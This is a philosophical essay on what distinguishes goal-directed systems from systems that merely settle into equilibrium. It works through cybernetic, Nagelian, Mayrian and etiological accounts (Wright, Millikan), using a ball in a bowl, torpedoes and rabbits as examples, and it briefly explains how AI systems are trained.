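# Selection history as the difference between goal-directed systems and systems that settle into equilibrium

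## Why a ball settling in a bowl looks goal-directed

A ball released inside a bowl rolls down, overshoots, rolls back and comes to rest at the bottom. It ends up there from many starting points, and it returns if someone pushes it. A hunting falcon also reaches its prey from many starting points and corrects for disturbances on the way. Yet most people would say that the falcon has a goal and the ball doesn't, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about what the difference is.

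Etiological accounts (from the Greek word for cause) distinguish goal-directed systems from systems that settle into equilibrium by their history. On these accounts, which begin with the philosophers Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan, a thing has a purpose only if its effects help to explain why it is there. Usually such a thing has a selection history, in which some process kept or copied it instead of its alternatives because of its effects. Wright and Millikan were opposing older theories rooted in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which were based only on how a system behaves and how its parts work now. The dispute now extends to AI systems, whose behaviour comes from training.

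Behaviour is *goal-directed* when it is for the sake of some outcome, and a system that behaves this way is also goal-directed. A physical system is *equilibrium-seeking* when it moves to a stable state under ordinary forces, as the ball does. *Plasticity* means reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. *Persistence* means returning to a path towards the outcome after a disturbance. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) illustrates both with a homing torpedo. The torpedo finds the target ship whether the crew launches it from the south or the west. If noise from passing whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the ship once they have gone.

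### The motion of the ball

Let x be the ball's distance from the bottom in centimetres, positive on one side and negative on the other. In a shallow bowl the ball obeys, to a good approximation,

m x'' = −k x − c x'

where m is the ball's mass, x' its velocity and x'' its acceleration. The term −k x is the pull of gravity along the slope, which grows with distance and always points towards the bottom. The term −c x' is friction, which opposes whatever motion the ball has. Take k/m = 5 and c/m = 2, with time in seconds. A ball released from rest at x₀ then follows

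x(t) = x₀ e^(−t) (cos 2t + ½ sin 2t).

The bracket oscillates and never exceeds about 1.12 in size, while the factor e^(−t) shrinks towards zero, so the ball settles at x = 0. Five seconds after release, it is within 0.25 mm of the bottom if it started at 3 cm, and within 0.4 mm if it started at −5 cm. If someone taps the resting ball so that it leaves the bottom at 10 cm per second, it travels out about 2.6 cm and settles back in the same way.

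For any positive m, k and c, friction drains energy from the ball as long as it moves, and the ball can stay at rest only at x = 0, because everywhere else gravity pulls it down the slope. In the equation, the ball's acceleration at each moment depends only on its position and velocity at that moment, not on any later state.

### Cybernetic theories of purpose

The modern debate starts with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which proposed to classify the behaviour of animals and machines by a single method that compares an object's inputs with its outputs and ignores its inner structure. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics* the work led Wiener to think of purposeful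 behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock does not meet this definition, although its maker had a purpose, because its movement tends to no final condition. A gun does not meet it either, since people can fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets it through negative feedback. Signals from the target reach the torpedo during its run, and the remaining error governs its steering. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same mechanism in the human body. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, make wider and wider swings as the glass gets close, much as a machine with badly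 damped feedback overshoots its target by more each time. The paper is not quite consistent about whether purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but also includes a class of purposeful behaviour without it, such as a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast for a signal to correct.

Philosophers then defined goal-directedness by outward behaviour. Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be able to modify its behaviour with respect to its target, and Richard Braithwaite in 1953 took plasticity as the distinguishing mark. Ernest Nagel, who gave the theory its most careful form in 1961 and 1977, used both plasticity and persistence. His standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent. When a person drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove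 water and the muscles change how fast they release it, which returns the water content to its usual level. Such a definition covers kidneys, falcons and torpedoes. It also avoids an old problem with purposes, which seem to make a future state the cause of a present one.

The ball passes this test too. It settles at the bottom whether it is released from 3 cm or −5 cm, which shows plasticity, and it returns there after a tap, which shows persistence. An observer who recorded only these movements would have to conclude that the ball passes. The philosopher Richard Taylor raised a similar case in 1950 in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, that of a pendulum that swings back to its lowest point after a gust of wind disturbs it. Systems that nobody would think have goals keep passing the tests for having one, which Mark Bedau calls the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed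 systems and the good*.

Nagel refused to call the ball goal-directed even to a small degree, because the label would then fit "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that a broken system would then have the wrong goal. A faulty thermostat that reliably holds a room at 35 degrees would have 35 degrees as its goal. It is also hard to decide what degrees of goal-directedness would measure. Lee and McShea, who do think it comes in degrees, score plasticity by how much longer a path is than a direct run to the goal. A ball in a bowl of thick oil slides straight to the bottom without overshooting, so it would get a perfect score. But they do not offer the score as a test of whether a system has a goal, and they apply it only to systems people already agree about, such as bacteria swimming towards a chemical attractant.

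The 1943 paper set two conditions that might have excluded the ball. One was that purposeful behaviour had to be *active*, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy of its output, whereas the ball's energy comes from gravity and from whoever lifted it. But this condition excludes too much. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a bird's soaring flight as passive because the bird only controls energy that remains outside it, yet a vulture soaring towards a carcass surely has a goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have dropped the condition in a 1950 paper, where they gave a magnetic compass as an example of a goal-directed thing.

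The other condition, negative feedback, is hard to deny to the ball, because the term −k x is a correction proportional to the error and opposite to it in sign. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, discusses a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Deeper water presses harder on the drain and flows out faster, so the depth settles where outflow equals inflow and returns to that level after a disturbance. Weinberger concludes that negative feedback does not distinguish even the Watt governor of a steam engine, a classic control device, from simpler stabilising processes. A defender of the feedback condition can ask for something narrower and close to what Nagel demanded, in which one part detects the error and a separate part acts on it.

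### Nagel's separate parts

Nagel required a goal-directed system to have several parts whose states can vary independently and which compensate for one another's changes. The Watt governor is an example. The engine turns a spindle, and two balls on hinged arms swing outward as the spindle speeds up. The arms are linked to a valve, so that a faster engine gets less steam. When the governor is disconnected, Nagel wrote, "any speed of the engine is compatible with any spread of the arms", because the linkage, rather than a law of nature, connects the two. He thought the ball in the bowl lacks this independence, because the laws of motion fix the restoring force for any given displacement of the ball.

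This contrast is real but surprisingly hard to turn into a condition that sorts the cases correctly. Bedau tries several versions. Requiring only two independent variables lets in a pendulum hanging from a rubber band, because its length changes with the temperature, which is independent of gravity. It also lets in a pendulum hanging from a balloon that rises and sinks with the air pressure. Requiring two independent *restoring* forces excludes both of these but lets in a steel bob swinging above a magnet. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet, but it also wrongly excludes the regulation of water in the blood, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water and not to each other.

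Nagel's later version requires that the balance between disturbance and correction come from the structure of the system and not from laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that the ball would not return if the bowl's sides were broken off, so its balance also depends on how the parts are arranged. If disconnecting the governor shows that the engine had a goal, then breaking the bowl shows the same about the ball.

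A system isn't goal-directed just because one part responds to changes in another. A follower of Nagel might use such a response to distinguish the governor from the bowl, since the governor's arms move in response to the engine, while the bowl's wall stays the same wherever the ball goes. But the bathtub's outflow also changes in response to its depth, and plugging the drain breaks that connection, yet nobody thinks a bathtub has a goal. Adding complexity doesn't make a system goal-directed either. Bedau's final example is a double pendulum with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band that warms and cools with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it still has no goal.

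Bedau's own proposal is that the ball lacks a beneficiary. If an animal's organ of balance were a marble in a bowl, the marble would roll exactly as it does in any other bowl, but it would have a function, something it is for rather than something it merely happens to do. Bedau attributes this to the good the organ does the animal, though one can accept the example and doubt that explanation. The same equation of motion describes the marble whether or not it has a function, so the equation alone is not enough to determine whether it has one.

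### Mayr's programs

The biologist Ernst Mayr's *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis* (1974) distinguishes processes by whether a program directs them. A *teleomatic* process reaches its end state through physical law alone, as when a rock falls or a red-hot bar of iron cools, and the ball's settling fits this description. A *teleonomic* process owes its direction to a program, a set of instructions that exists before the process begins. (Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomic" in 1958 under the influence of cybernetics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996).) A salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched follows such a program, so the stream need not act on the salmon from the future. In Mayr's view, feedback helps a teleonomic process reach its goal more precisely but does not give it that goal.

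Okasha (2022) weighs several of Nagel's objections in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. One is that the knee reflex runs on a program if anything in the body does, yet it does not seem to be directed at a goal. Nagel also argued that consistently excluding automatic processes would exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to count as teleonomic. His main objection was that nobody can see the program, so people must be judging by something else when they say that an animal has a goal. Okasha rightly finds this last objection weak, because how people recognise a goal is a separate question from what a goal consists in. Behaviour could be good evidence of a program without being what makes an animal goal-directed.

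The meaning of "program" is harder to settle. If any structure that steers a process to its end counts, the curve of the bowl is a program for reaching the bottom. Mayr clearly wanted something narrower. In his mature view, as Okasha presents it, the program is an *evolved* one, above all a set of instructions in DNA that natural selection has built up over many generations. This definition excludes the bowl, but part of what now separates the salmon from the ball is how the salmon's instructions arose, so the reply works better with an appeal to history than without one.

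### Goals that nothing ever reaches

The ball shows that the behavioural theories count too many things as goal-directed. Israel Scheffler argued from 1959 onwards that they also exclude some behaviour that is goal-directed. People who searched for the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone had a goal, but an object that does not exist cannot send back signals to correct their course, and they cannot reach it by a variety of routes.

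Scheffler's other example is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse comes out. The cat is after a mouse, but its behavior fits many other outcomes equally well. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, examines the obvious fix, which is to ask what the cat would do in other circumstances. If a mouse appeared, the cat would chase it. But if a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would go for the cream, even though it was not crouching there for cream. This test can also miss the real goal. If the cat's owner put down some salmon just as a mouse came out, the cat would leave the mouse alone, even though it had been waiting for a mouse.

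It is hard to repair the account by adding that the cat would catch the mouse if no obstacle intervened. The possible obstacles are endless, and if "obstacle" just means whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the condition is trivially true. Tugby does not claim to have ruled out every repair. Still, a theory that starts from successful behaviour needs something else to explain what an unsuccessful animal was trying to do.

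A ball glued halfway up the side of the bowl will never reach the bottom, but it has not failed at anything. The cat can fail, and so can the torpedo that chases a decoy, which suggests that having a goal involves a standard that present behaviour may fall short of. Plasticity and persistence do not supply such a standard. In 1973, Wright proposed asking instead whether the behaviour occurs because of what it brings about.

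### How AI systems learn

Programmers don't write explicit instructions for much of what a modern AI system does. The system's core is a neural network, a very large formula that uses many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, to turn an input into an output. When the outputs are actions, the network gives the system a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Engineers usually find good weights by *gradient descent*. A computer calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error, shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error most, and repeats this many times. Textbooks often illustrate this as a ball rolling down a landscape whose height represents the error.

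In *supervised learning*, every training example comes with the correct output, such as the word "cat" for a photograph of a cat, and the error measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. *Reinforcement learning* uses a *reward* instead of correct outputs. The reward is a number that scores what the system's actions led to, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely in similar situations. A system learning chess might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no score for individual moves.

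## Wright's test: does the behaviour occur because of what it brings about?

In "Explanation and Teleology" (1972), the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that stating the goal of a behaviour means explaining why it occurs. If a rabbit runs in order to get away from a fox, it runs partly because running gets rabbits away from foxes. Plasticity and persistence don't capture this, because they describe only a pattern of movement, and the same pattern can have very different causes. Wright applied a similar idea to functions in "Functions" (1973) and brought the two together in a book, *Teleological Explanations* (1976).

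### The formula for goals

Wright started from *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) by Charles Taylor, who is not the Richard Taylor of the pendulum. Charles Taylor had proposed that purposive behaviour occurs because the goal requires it. This is too strong, since a rabbit could often have escaped by a different path, and then its goal did not require the path it took. Wright therefore weakened "requires" to "tends to bring about". Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, a chapter with the same title as Wright's book, sets out the result. An agent S does B for the sake of G if and only if

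(i) B tends to bring about G, and

(ii) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Wright explained the "because" in (ii) as "is brought about by the fact that", so (ii) is a claim about what causes the behaviour. He thought that teleological explanations also give causes, so the contrast between causal and teleological explanation is, in his words, "among etiologies, not between etiologies and something else". An explanation is teleological when the cause it cites is a fact about the behaviour's own consequences.

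The word "tends" allows Wright's test to cover the cat at the empty mousehole. Crouching at mouseholes often leads to catching a mouse, so the cat's crouching tends to have that result even if no mouse comes out today. It does not tend to produce cream, so the test does not count the bowl of cream as the cat's goal. The search for the Holy Grail is a harder case, because no way of searching tends to find an object that does not exist.

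### Why functions need a different formula

Wright's formula for functions looks much like his formula for goals. The function of X is Z if and only if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A watch has a sweep-second hand because it makes seconds easier to read, and rifles have safety catches because the catches prevent accidental shots. The formula also excludes effects that are merely useful. In a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, noses hold up glasses, but people do not have noses for that reason.

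Wright kept the formulas apart because only behaviour is goal-directed in the basic sense, and torpedoes and generals count as goal-directed because of how they behave. Chairs and windpipes have functions but do not behave. Some behaviour, such as blinking, has a function but no goal, and when behaviour has both, the two can differ. Wright's example is a kind of freshwater plankton that changes its depth over the day. Its goal is to keep the light around it constant, which experimenters can check by moving artificial lamps. The function of the behaviour is to keep its oxygen supply constant, because the amount of oxygen in the water normally varies with the sunlight.

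Before Wright, Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel had also treated "the function of the heart is to pump blood" as part of an explanation of why animals have hearts. Hempel took the statement to imply that the heart is sufficient for pumping blood, and Nagel took it to imply that the heart is necessary. But neither relation explains how animals came to have hearts, because an animal's need for something does not by itself produce it.

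Robert Cummins rejected the shared assumption in 1975. He thought that functional statements explain what a system can do, not why its parts are there. The heart's pumping helps to explain how the body delivers oxygen to its tissues, whatever the origin of hearts. This seems a good kind of explanation, but it doesn't distinguish the ball from the falcon, since the slope of the bowl likewise helps to explain how the ball can return to the bottom. It also can't account for malfunction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. On Cummins's analysis, a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because of a hole between its chambers lacks the function of doing so, a consequence he accepted.

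### Oxygen in the blood

Condition (a) alone would count some effects as functions when they are not. Oxygen is in human blood because it combines readily with haemoglobin, the protein that carries it in red blood cells, so combining with haemoglobin meets condition (a). But oxygen's function there is to provide energy through reactions in the body's cells. Condition (b) gives the right answer because the release of energy is a consequence of oxygen's being in the blood, whereas combining with haemoglobin is how oxygen gets there.

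Condition (b) is not enough alone either. Wright imagines that carbon monoxide, which also combines with haemoglobin, suddenly becomes able to supply our cells with energy, and that the air fills with it. Carbon monoxide would then be in our blood, and energy would be a consequence of its being there. But it would be there because it combines with haemoglobin, not because it provides energy, so providing energy would not be its function. Oxygen is different because animals evolved lungs and haemoglobin that bring it into the blood, and they did so because oxygen provides energy once it is there.

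### Selection by consequences

Wright called the process behind such cases *consequence-selection* and distinguished it from mere discrimination, in which a process responds differently to different items because of some property they have. Haemoglobin discriminates because it takes up oxygen but not nitrogen. It takes up carbon monoxide, which can kill, more than 200 times as readily as oxygen, because its uptake depends only on the chemistry of binding. In consequence-selection, an item is there because of what follows from its being there. A watchmaker who adds a second hand so that people can read the seconds selects it for its consequences. Natural selection also selects items for their consequences, but without foresight. Animals whose kidneys removed waste from the blood survived and had offspring more often than animals whose kidneys did this badly, so today's animals have kidneys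 because kidneys remove waste.

An item can also gain a function after it first appears. Wright's example is a ripple that develops by accident in a conveyor belt and proves useful. Suppose it shakes crooked boxes into line. At first this is not its function, since the ripple is there only because the belt wore unevenly. But if engineers notice the effect and leave the ripple in place because of it, lining up boxes becomes its function. Only the reason the ripple is still there has changed, since its shape and effect are the same as before and nobody has copied it.

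### A rabbit, a torpedo and a ball

A rabbit that runs from a fox meets both conditions of the formula for goals. Running tends to take it away from the fox, and it runs because running has this effect. If the fox came from the other side, the rabbit would run the other way. If the rabbit instead slips and tumbles down a bank, away from the fox, the tumbling meets condition (i). But it fails condition (ii), because the rabbit would have tumbled down the same bank even if the fox had been waiting at the bottom.

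Wright thought that people can often simply see that behaviour has a goal: "the rabbit is fleeing, the cat stalking, the squirrel building a nest". On his account, plasticity and persistence can still be good evidence for a goal, since they suggest that an animal behaves as it does because of what the behaviour brings about. But they don't define what it is to have a goal.

A homing torpedo also passes Wright's test. When the ship's engine noise is louder on the left, the torpedo turns left, which tends to bring it to the ship. It turns left because its designers connected the listening device to the rudder that way, and they did so because torpedoes with this connection tend to reach ships.

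The ball passes condition (i), since rolling down the side of the bowl tends to bring it to the bottom. Bedau does not apply Wright's formula to the marble in the bowl, so this application is not his. Condition (ii) requires that the ball roll *because* rolling tends to bring it to the bottom. Suppose someone glues a small wall across the bowl 1 cm from the bottom, then releases the ball from rest at 3 cm on the same side. Rolling no longer tends to bring the ball to the bottom. Yet by the equation of motion the ball starts with the same acceleration as before, 15 cm per second per second, and for about 0.7 seconds, until it hits the wall, it moves exactly as it would without the wall. Gravity and the slope under the ball explain the rolling, and where the rolling leads adds nothing to the explanation.

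The bottom of the bowl explains where the ball ends up, but condition (ii) concerns why the ball rolls. One can say where the ball will end up without knowing where it started, because the bottom is the only place where it can stay at rest. In 1983 the philosopher Elliott Sober called explanations of this type *equilibrium explanations*. His example was the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. If one sex becomes rarer, parents who produce more of that sex have more grandchildren on average, and this moves the ratio back towards one to one, whichever sex is rarer.

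Wright's test can give a different result for the same device when its origin is different. Besides the marble that serves as an organ of balance, Bedau describes an instrument in which a marble in a bowl shows whether the surface under it is stable. Someone built the instrument because a marble behaves differently on stable and shaky surfaces, so by Wright's formula its function is to show whether the surface is stable. Bedau again appeals to a benefit, this time to the instrument's users, but he also points out that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom does not make the marble and bowl goal-directed. Wright's account easily explains this, because caring about the marble's motion after the fact plays no part in causing it.

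### Dependence now or selection in the past

The ball is a little harder to exclude than the glued wall suggests. The torpedo turns towards the ship's new position if the ship moves, but the ball also rolls towards the new lowest point if someone tilts the bowl. Although the wall stopped the ball without changing how it rolled beforehand, a net that the torpedo could not detect would likewise stop the torpedo without changing how it steered beforehand. If condition (ii) requires only that present behaviour vary with what would lead to the goal, the ball meets it about as well as the torpedo does.

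The clearest difference between the torpedo and the ball is in how their mechanisms came about. The torpedo's listening device is connected to its rudder because that connection brings torpedoes to ships. If the first design had turned away from ships, the engineers would have changed it. Gravity and the curve of an ordinary bowl work together, but not because of where they take the ball. This suggests that condition (ii) is really about selection history, at least for simple mechanisms such as the torpedo's.

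But Wright's plankton seem to support the opposite reading. Natural selection presumably kept their daily movement because it secured oxygen. If selection history alone determined the movement's goal, that goal would be a constant supply of oxygen, and Wright's distinction between the movement's goal and its function would disappear. Wright's answer is that the goal is constant light, and to reach it we have to look at what the behaviour depends on now. The plankton respond to an artificial lamp even though the lamp does not change the oxygen in the water around them.

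One could keep both verdicts by using selection history to determine whether a system has a goal at all, and present dependence to determine which outcome the goal is. The ball would then have no goal, and the plankton's goal would be constant light. This proposal goes beyond Wright's formula, and it has a drawback. A torpedo that steers by engine noise would have the noise as its goal, while hitting ships would only be its function. If it chased a decoy that made the right noise, it would be successfully pursuing its goal and failing only at its function.

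### How a tendency can be a cause

In *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* (1983), Nissen objects that Wright's analysis does not remove the threat of reverse causation, in which a rabbit's escape would have to cause the running that leads to it.

The best reply is that condition (ii) makes the cause the fact that running tends to lead to escape, not the escape itself. That fact is true before the rabbit escapes, and even if the fox catches it. Everyday explanations often cite tendencies too. A factory keeps its petrol away from flames because petrol tends to burn, and nobody thinks a future fire caused the precaution.

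That removes the backward step, but it does not explain how a tendency brings anything about. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, describes a dispute over this between Wright and Ruth Millikan. Millikan wanted to put condition (ii) in the past tense, so that the present behaviour occurs because past instances of it tended to bring about G. Wright refused, and Millikan replied that he had not explained how a truth about the present case could cause something else to be true at the same moment.

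Koons defends Wright's use of the present tense. In his view, that a kind of behaviour tends to bring about G is a timeless fact about how likely one kind of event is to follow from another, not a fact about the present case. He thinks such facts can enter into causal explanations, and he calls this *higher-order causation* because the causal connection between B and G is itself among the causes of B.

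Koons seems right that such explanations make sense, but something must still connect a timeless fact to what a particular rabbit does on a particular day. In the factory, people who know what petrol does provide that connection. For the rabbit, the connection is earlier rabbits that ran from foxes and survived to have offspring. Millikan wanted the formula to include this history.

A behaviour's tendency to bring about a result can also help to cause that behaviour without any past successes. Before any torpedo has reached a ship by turning towards its noise, engineers can calculate that turning this way will bring one there. The first torpedo they launch then turns because turning tends to bring it to the ship, so it meets Wright's condition but not Millikan's as it stands. The same would be true of an animal that formed by pure chance, provided that it could compare escape routes and take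 one because it led away from the fox. Wright's formula for goals therefore does not strictly require a selection history. It requires that the tendency help to cause the behaviour in some way, and selection is one way for this to happen without anyone foreseeing the result.

The formula for functions depends on the past more directly because it explains why something is there. Whatever brought a kidney about, for example, happened before the kidney existed.

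### Human action

Nissen also attacks the link Wright drew between people and other animals. Wright modelled explanations of animals' goal-directed behaviour on explanations of human action. He held that talk of animals' goals extends talk of human ones by metaphor, so if a person's reasons and motives help to explain what brought about an action, an animal's goals should explain its behaviour in a similar way. Nissen denies that intentional human action has the structure Wright describes. If he is right, the metaphor cannot carry that structure over to animals.

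There is an obvious reason to agree with him. A woman who writes to a shop to get a refund acts because she wants the money and believes that a letter will get it. Her action does not seem to depend on whether the belief is true. Some scientists have this kind of explanation in mind when they call an animal's behaviour goal-directed. According to Okasha, researchers who study animal minds use the term for behaviour that results from a mental representation of a goal.

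A defender of Wright can answer that a tendency often causes an action through a belief, though this works only when the belief is true and suitably connected to the facts. The woman may have seen letters get refunds, because they often do, and so believe that they get refunds. The tendency then helps to cause her letter. But someone who performs a rain dance does it for the sake of rain, and dancing does not tend to bring rain, so the dance fails even condition (i). The search for the Grail fails for the same reason. Replacing the tendency with a *believed* tendency would fix both cases, but then the formula for people would differ from the formula for rabbits and plankton.

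Nissen's objection is therefore a serious problem for Wright's claim that a single structure covers human and animal purposes. It is a much smaller problem for the formula as an account of animals and torpedoes, because one can set aside the story about metaphor and judge the formula by whether it picks out the right cases.

### Equilibria that keep themselves going

Judged this way, Wright's formula for functions has trouble with equilibrium-seeking systems more active than the ball. Koons gives the example of ice that holds open a crack in a rock and remains there because the crack stays open. The ice is there because it keeps the crack open, and the open crack is a consequence of the ice, so by Wright's formula the function of the ice is to keep the crack open.

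Koons's other example is a channel in which fast-flowing water washes away silt that would otherwise build up and slow the flow. Koons presents this as a problem about functions, but it seems to affect goals as well. The fast flow tends to keep the channel clear, and it continues because it does so, which appears to satisfy both conditions of the formula for goals. Yet nobody thinks the water flows fast in order to keep its channel clear.

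Koons thinks that any system in dynamic equilibrium, where feedback maintains a stable state, will pass Wright's test for functions. This is probably too broad, because the ball still fails. Once at rest, it does nothing to keep itself or the bottom of the bowl in place. The water passes because its flow maintains the conditions for more flow. Wright's analysis excludes the simplest systems that settle into equilibrium but includes some that sustain themselves.

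The philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued in 1976 that a real function must also contribute to an organism's welfare, which would exclude the ice and the water because they have no welfare. Koons worries that simply adding this requirement would leave only a verbal dispute, in which Wright and Woodfield define "function" differently. He proposes instead that a thing's functions must form a largely harmonious system, in which most of them support one another, and that this harmony must help to explain why things of that kind exist. An animal's heart, lungs and kidneys meet this requirement, but the ice in the crack has no such system.

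Another repair, closer to Wright's own idea of selection, would exclude the ice because nothing kept it in preference to an alternative that would have let the crack close. But neither of Wright's formulas mentions alternatives, and critics soon found artificial cases that exposed the same flaw, such as the leaking gas hose Christopher Boorse described in 1976.

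## Counterexamples to Wright, and Millikan's requirement of a lineage

Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample in "Wright on Functions" (1976). A scientist builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine gas. After switching it on, he notices a break in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks him unconscious before he can mend it. If X is the break and Z is the release of gas, Wright's formula for functions gives two conditions.

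(a) The break is there because it releases gas. If no gas had come out, the scientist would have stayed awake and mended the hose.

(b) The release of gas is a consequence of the break's being there. This is also true, because an intact hose would not leak.

By the formula, then, the break has two functions, to release gas and to knock out the scientist. But the break is a fault with no function, and it lasts only because it happens to disable the one person who would remove it.

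### Stable states that maintain themselves

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, adapted Boorse's examples into one without people. A small rock holds up a larger rock in a fast stream, and if it did not, the water would wash the small rock away. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functional explanation* gives a version in which the small rock is a pebble.

The pebble stays put as long as friction can withstand the push of the water. Suppose friction can withstand a push of up to 0.6 times the force pressing the pebble onto the stream bed, the pebble weighs 0.2 newtons under water, and the current pushes it with 0.4 newtons. On its own, the pebble can resist only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 newtons, so the current carries it off. If it props up a rock that presses on it with 10 newtons, it can resist 0.6 × 10.2 = 6.12 newtons, and it stays. So the pebble is there because it props up the rock,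 and it props up the rock as a consequence of being there. Both of Wright's conditions hold, yet nobody thinks the pebble's function is to prop up the rock.

Mark Bedau's "Where's the Good in Teleology?" (1992) contains a similar case that also affects Wright's formula for goals. A stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. Creating the backwash tends to keep the stick against the rock, which satisfies condition (i). The stick keeps creating the backwash because it is still against the rock, and it is still there because of the backwash, so condition (ii) seems to hold too. The formula then implies that the stick creates the backwash for the sake of staying where it is.

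According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Wright conceded in 2010 that his original analysis gives the wrong result in a similar case, in which a man grips an electrified pole and cannot let go because of the current. The analysis implies that the function of the man's grip is to let electricity run through him.

Like Koons's ice and fast-flowing water, these are stable states that persist because of their own effects. But the stick, like the ball, is only settling into an equilibrium. The backwash presses the stick back after a slight nudge, but a push that is too strong makes it float away. So a theory that distinguishes goal-directed systems from equilibrium-seeking ones can't rely only on a thing's persisting because of what it does.

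Wright himself amended his analysis to require that the consequence be a "virtue", which for natural selection he took to mean an adaptive consequence. This excludes the grip on the pole and the break in the hose, and probably the pebble and the stick, which have no interests to serve. But the amendment needs an account of what counts as a virtue, and once virtue in living things is defined as adaptation, the analysis depends largely on natural selection.

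One could also accept that the pebble and the stick have very modest purposes. In *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, Babcock (2023) argues that every attempt he examines to keep purposes out of lifeless nature fails, and concludes that even the ball in the bowl is goal-directed, though "just barely". He thinks the ball seems purposeless mainly because its motion is so easy to explain. If scientists discovered a law that predicted exactly how microbes search for food, the microbes would look more like falling rocks, but their behaviour would be no less goal-directed. This is right about the microbes, but it doesn't show that the ball belongs with them. On an etiological account, microbes also remain goal-directed however predictable they are, because discovering a law would not change how they came to search for food.

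### Copying and lineages

Ruth Millikan excludes such cases differently in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She assigns functions only to items that belong to a lineage of copies, or to things that such lineages produce.

Millikan's definition starts with *reproduction*. One item is a reproduction of another if it shares some property with the earlier item because the earlier item had it. If the earlier item had been different in that respect, the later one would have been different in the same way. A photocopy is a reproduction of the original page because changing a word on the page would have changed the same word on the copy. Two balls that settle in the same bowl come to rest at the same point, but neither is a reproduction of the other in this respect, because if the first had stuck to the side, the second would still have rolled to the bottom.

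A *reproductively established family* is, in the simplest case, a set of items that share a character because they all derive it by copying from the same model or models. Copies of a gene form such a family. Hearts are more complicated because a child's heart isn't copied from a parent's. If a surgeon alters a mother's heart, her later children don't inherit the change. But the genes that build hearts are copies of earlier genes, and building hearts is one of their functions. The hearts they build in the normal way form what Millikan calls a higher-order family. A malformed heart can also belong to this family if the process that produced it was close enough to the normal one.

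The *direct proper function* of an item depends on its family. Suppose an item m belongs to a family whose members have a character C. In slightly simplified form, m has the direct proper function F if and only if

(1) some of m's ancestors did F,

(2) among a group that included these ancestors and other items without C, having C went together with doing F, partly because C helped to cause F, and

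(3) this connection between C and F helps to explain why m exists.

Condition (2) brings in selection among variants, since it compares items that have the character with items that lack it. Condition (3) requires that the difference between them affect what is there now. (Millikan also recognises *derived* proper functions, which an item gets from the function of whatever produced it.)

Suppose half of a population of rabbits inherit a tendency to run when a shadow moves, and the other half don't. Foxes attack every rabbit once before it breeds. Of the rabbits that run, 80 per cent escape, compared with 40 per cent of the others. If all survivors have the same number of offspring, and the offspring are like their parents, the ratio of runners to non-runners doubles in each generation. After ten generations there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runners for every non-runner. Escape from foxes is then a direct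 proper function of the tendency to run. Running also makes a noise, and ancestral runners made this noise more often than non-runners. But the noise did not help them survive, so it does not explain why today's runners exist, and it fails condition (3).

Philosophers dispute how much such a history explains. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia, Robert Cummins and Elliott Sober deny that selection explains why a particular organism has a trait, because the organism has it as a result of its inherited genes. Sober compares selection to a teacher who admits only children who can already read. The admissions policy explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any one child can. Defenders reply that selection made the trait more common and so helps to explain why this organism has it. They can also point out that, unlike organisms in a lineage, the children in the room are not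 descended from one another. A rabbit alive today exists partly because a particular ancestor escaped from a fox, and that ancestor escaped partly because it ran. This satisfies Millikan's condition (3), which requires an explanation of why the item exists.

### The hose, the stick and the ball again

The break in the hose has no direct proper function, because it isn't a copy of an earlier break. Copying alone would not give it one either. If a faulty mould put the same break in every hose a factory made, the later breaks would resemble the earlier ones because of the mould, not because earlier breaks released gas or knocked anyone out. Like the original break, the stick and the pebble have no direct proper function, because neither owes its position to an earlier stick or pebble in a similar one.

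A ball from a factory does belong to a lineage. Manufacturers copy earlier balls because people enjoyed throwing and kicking them, not because those balls settled at the bottoms of bowls. On Millikan's theory, a ball can therefore have a function in a game while its settling in a bowl has none. If manufacturers did copy a ball because it settled, as they might for Bedau's instrument that uses a marble to test whether a surface is stable, settling would be part of that ball's function.

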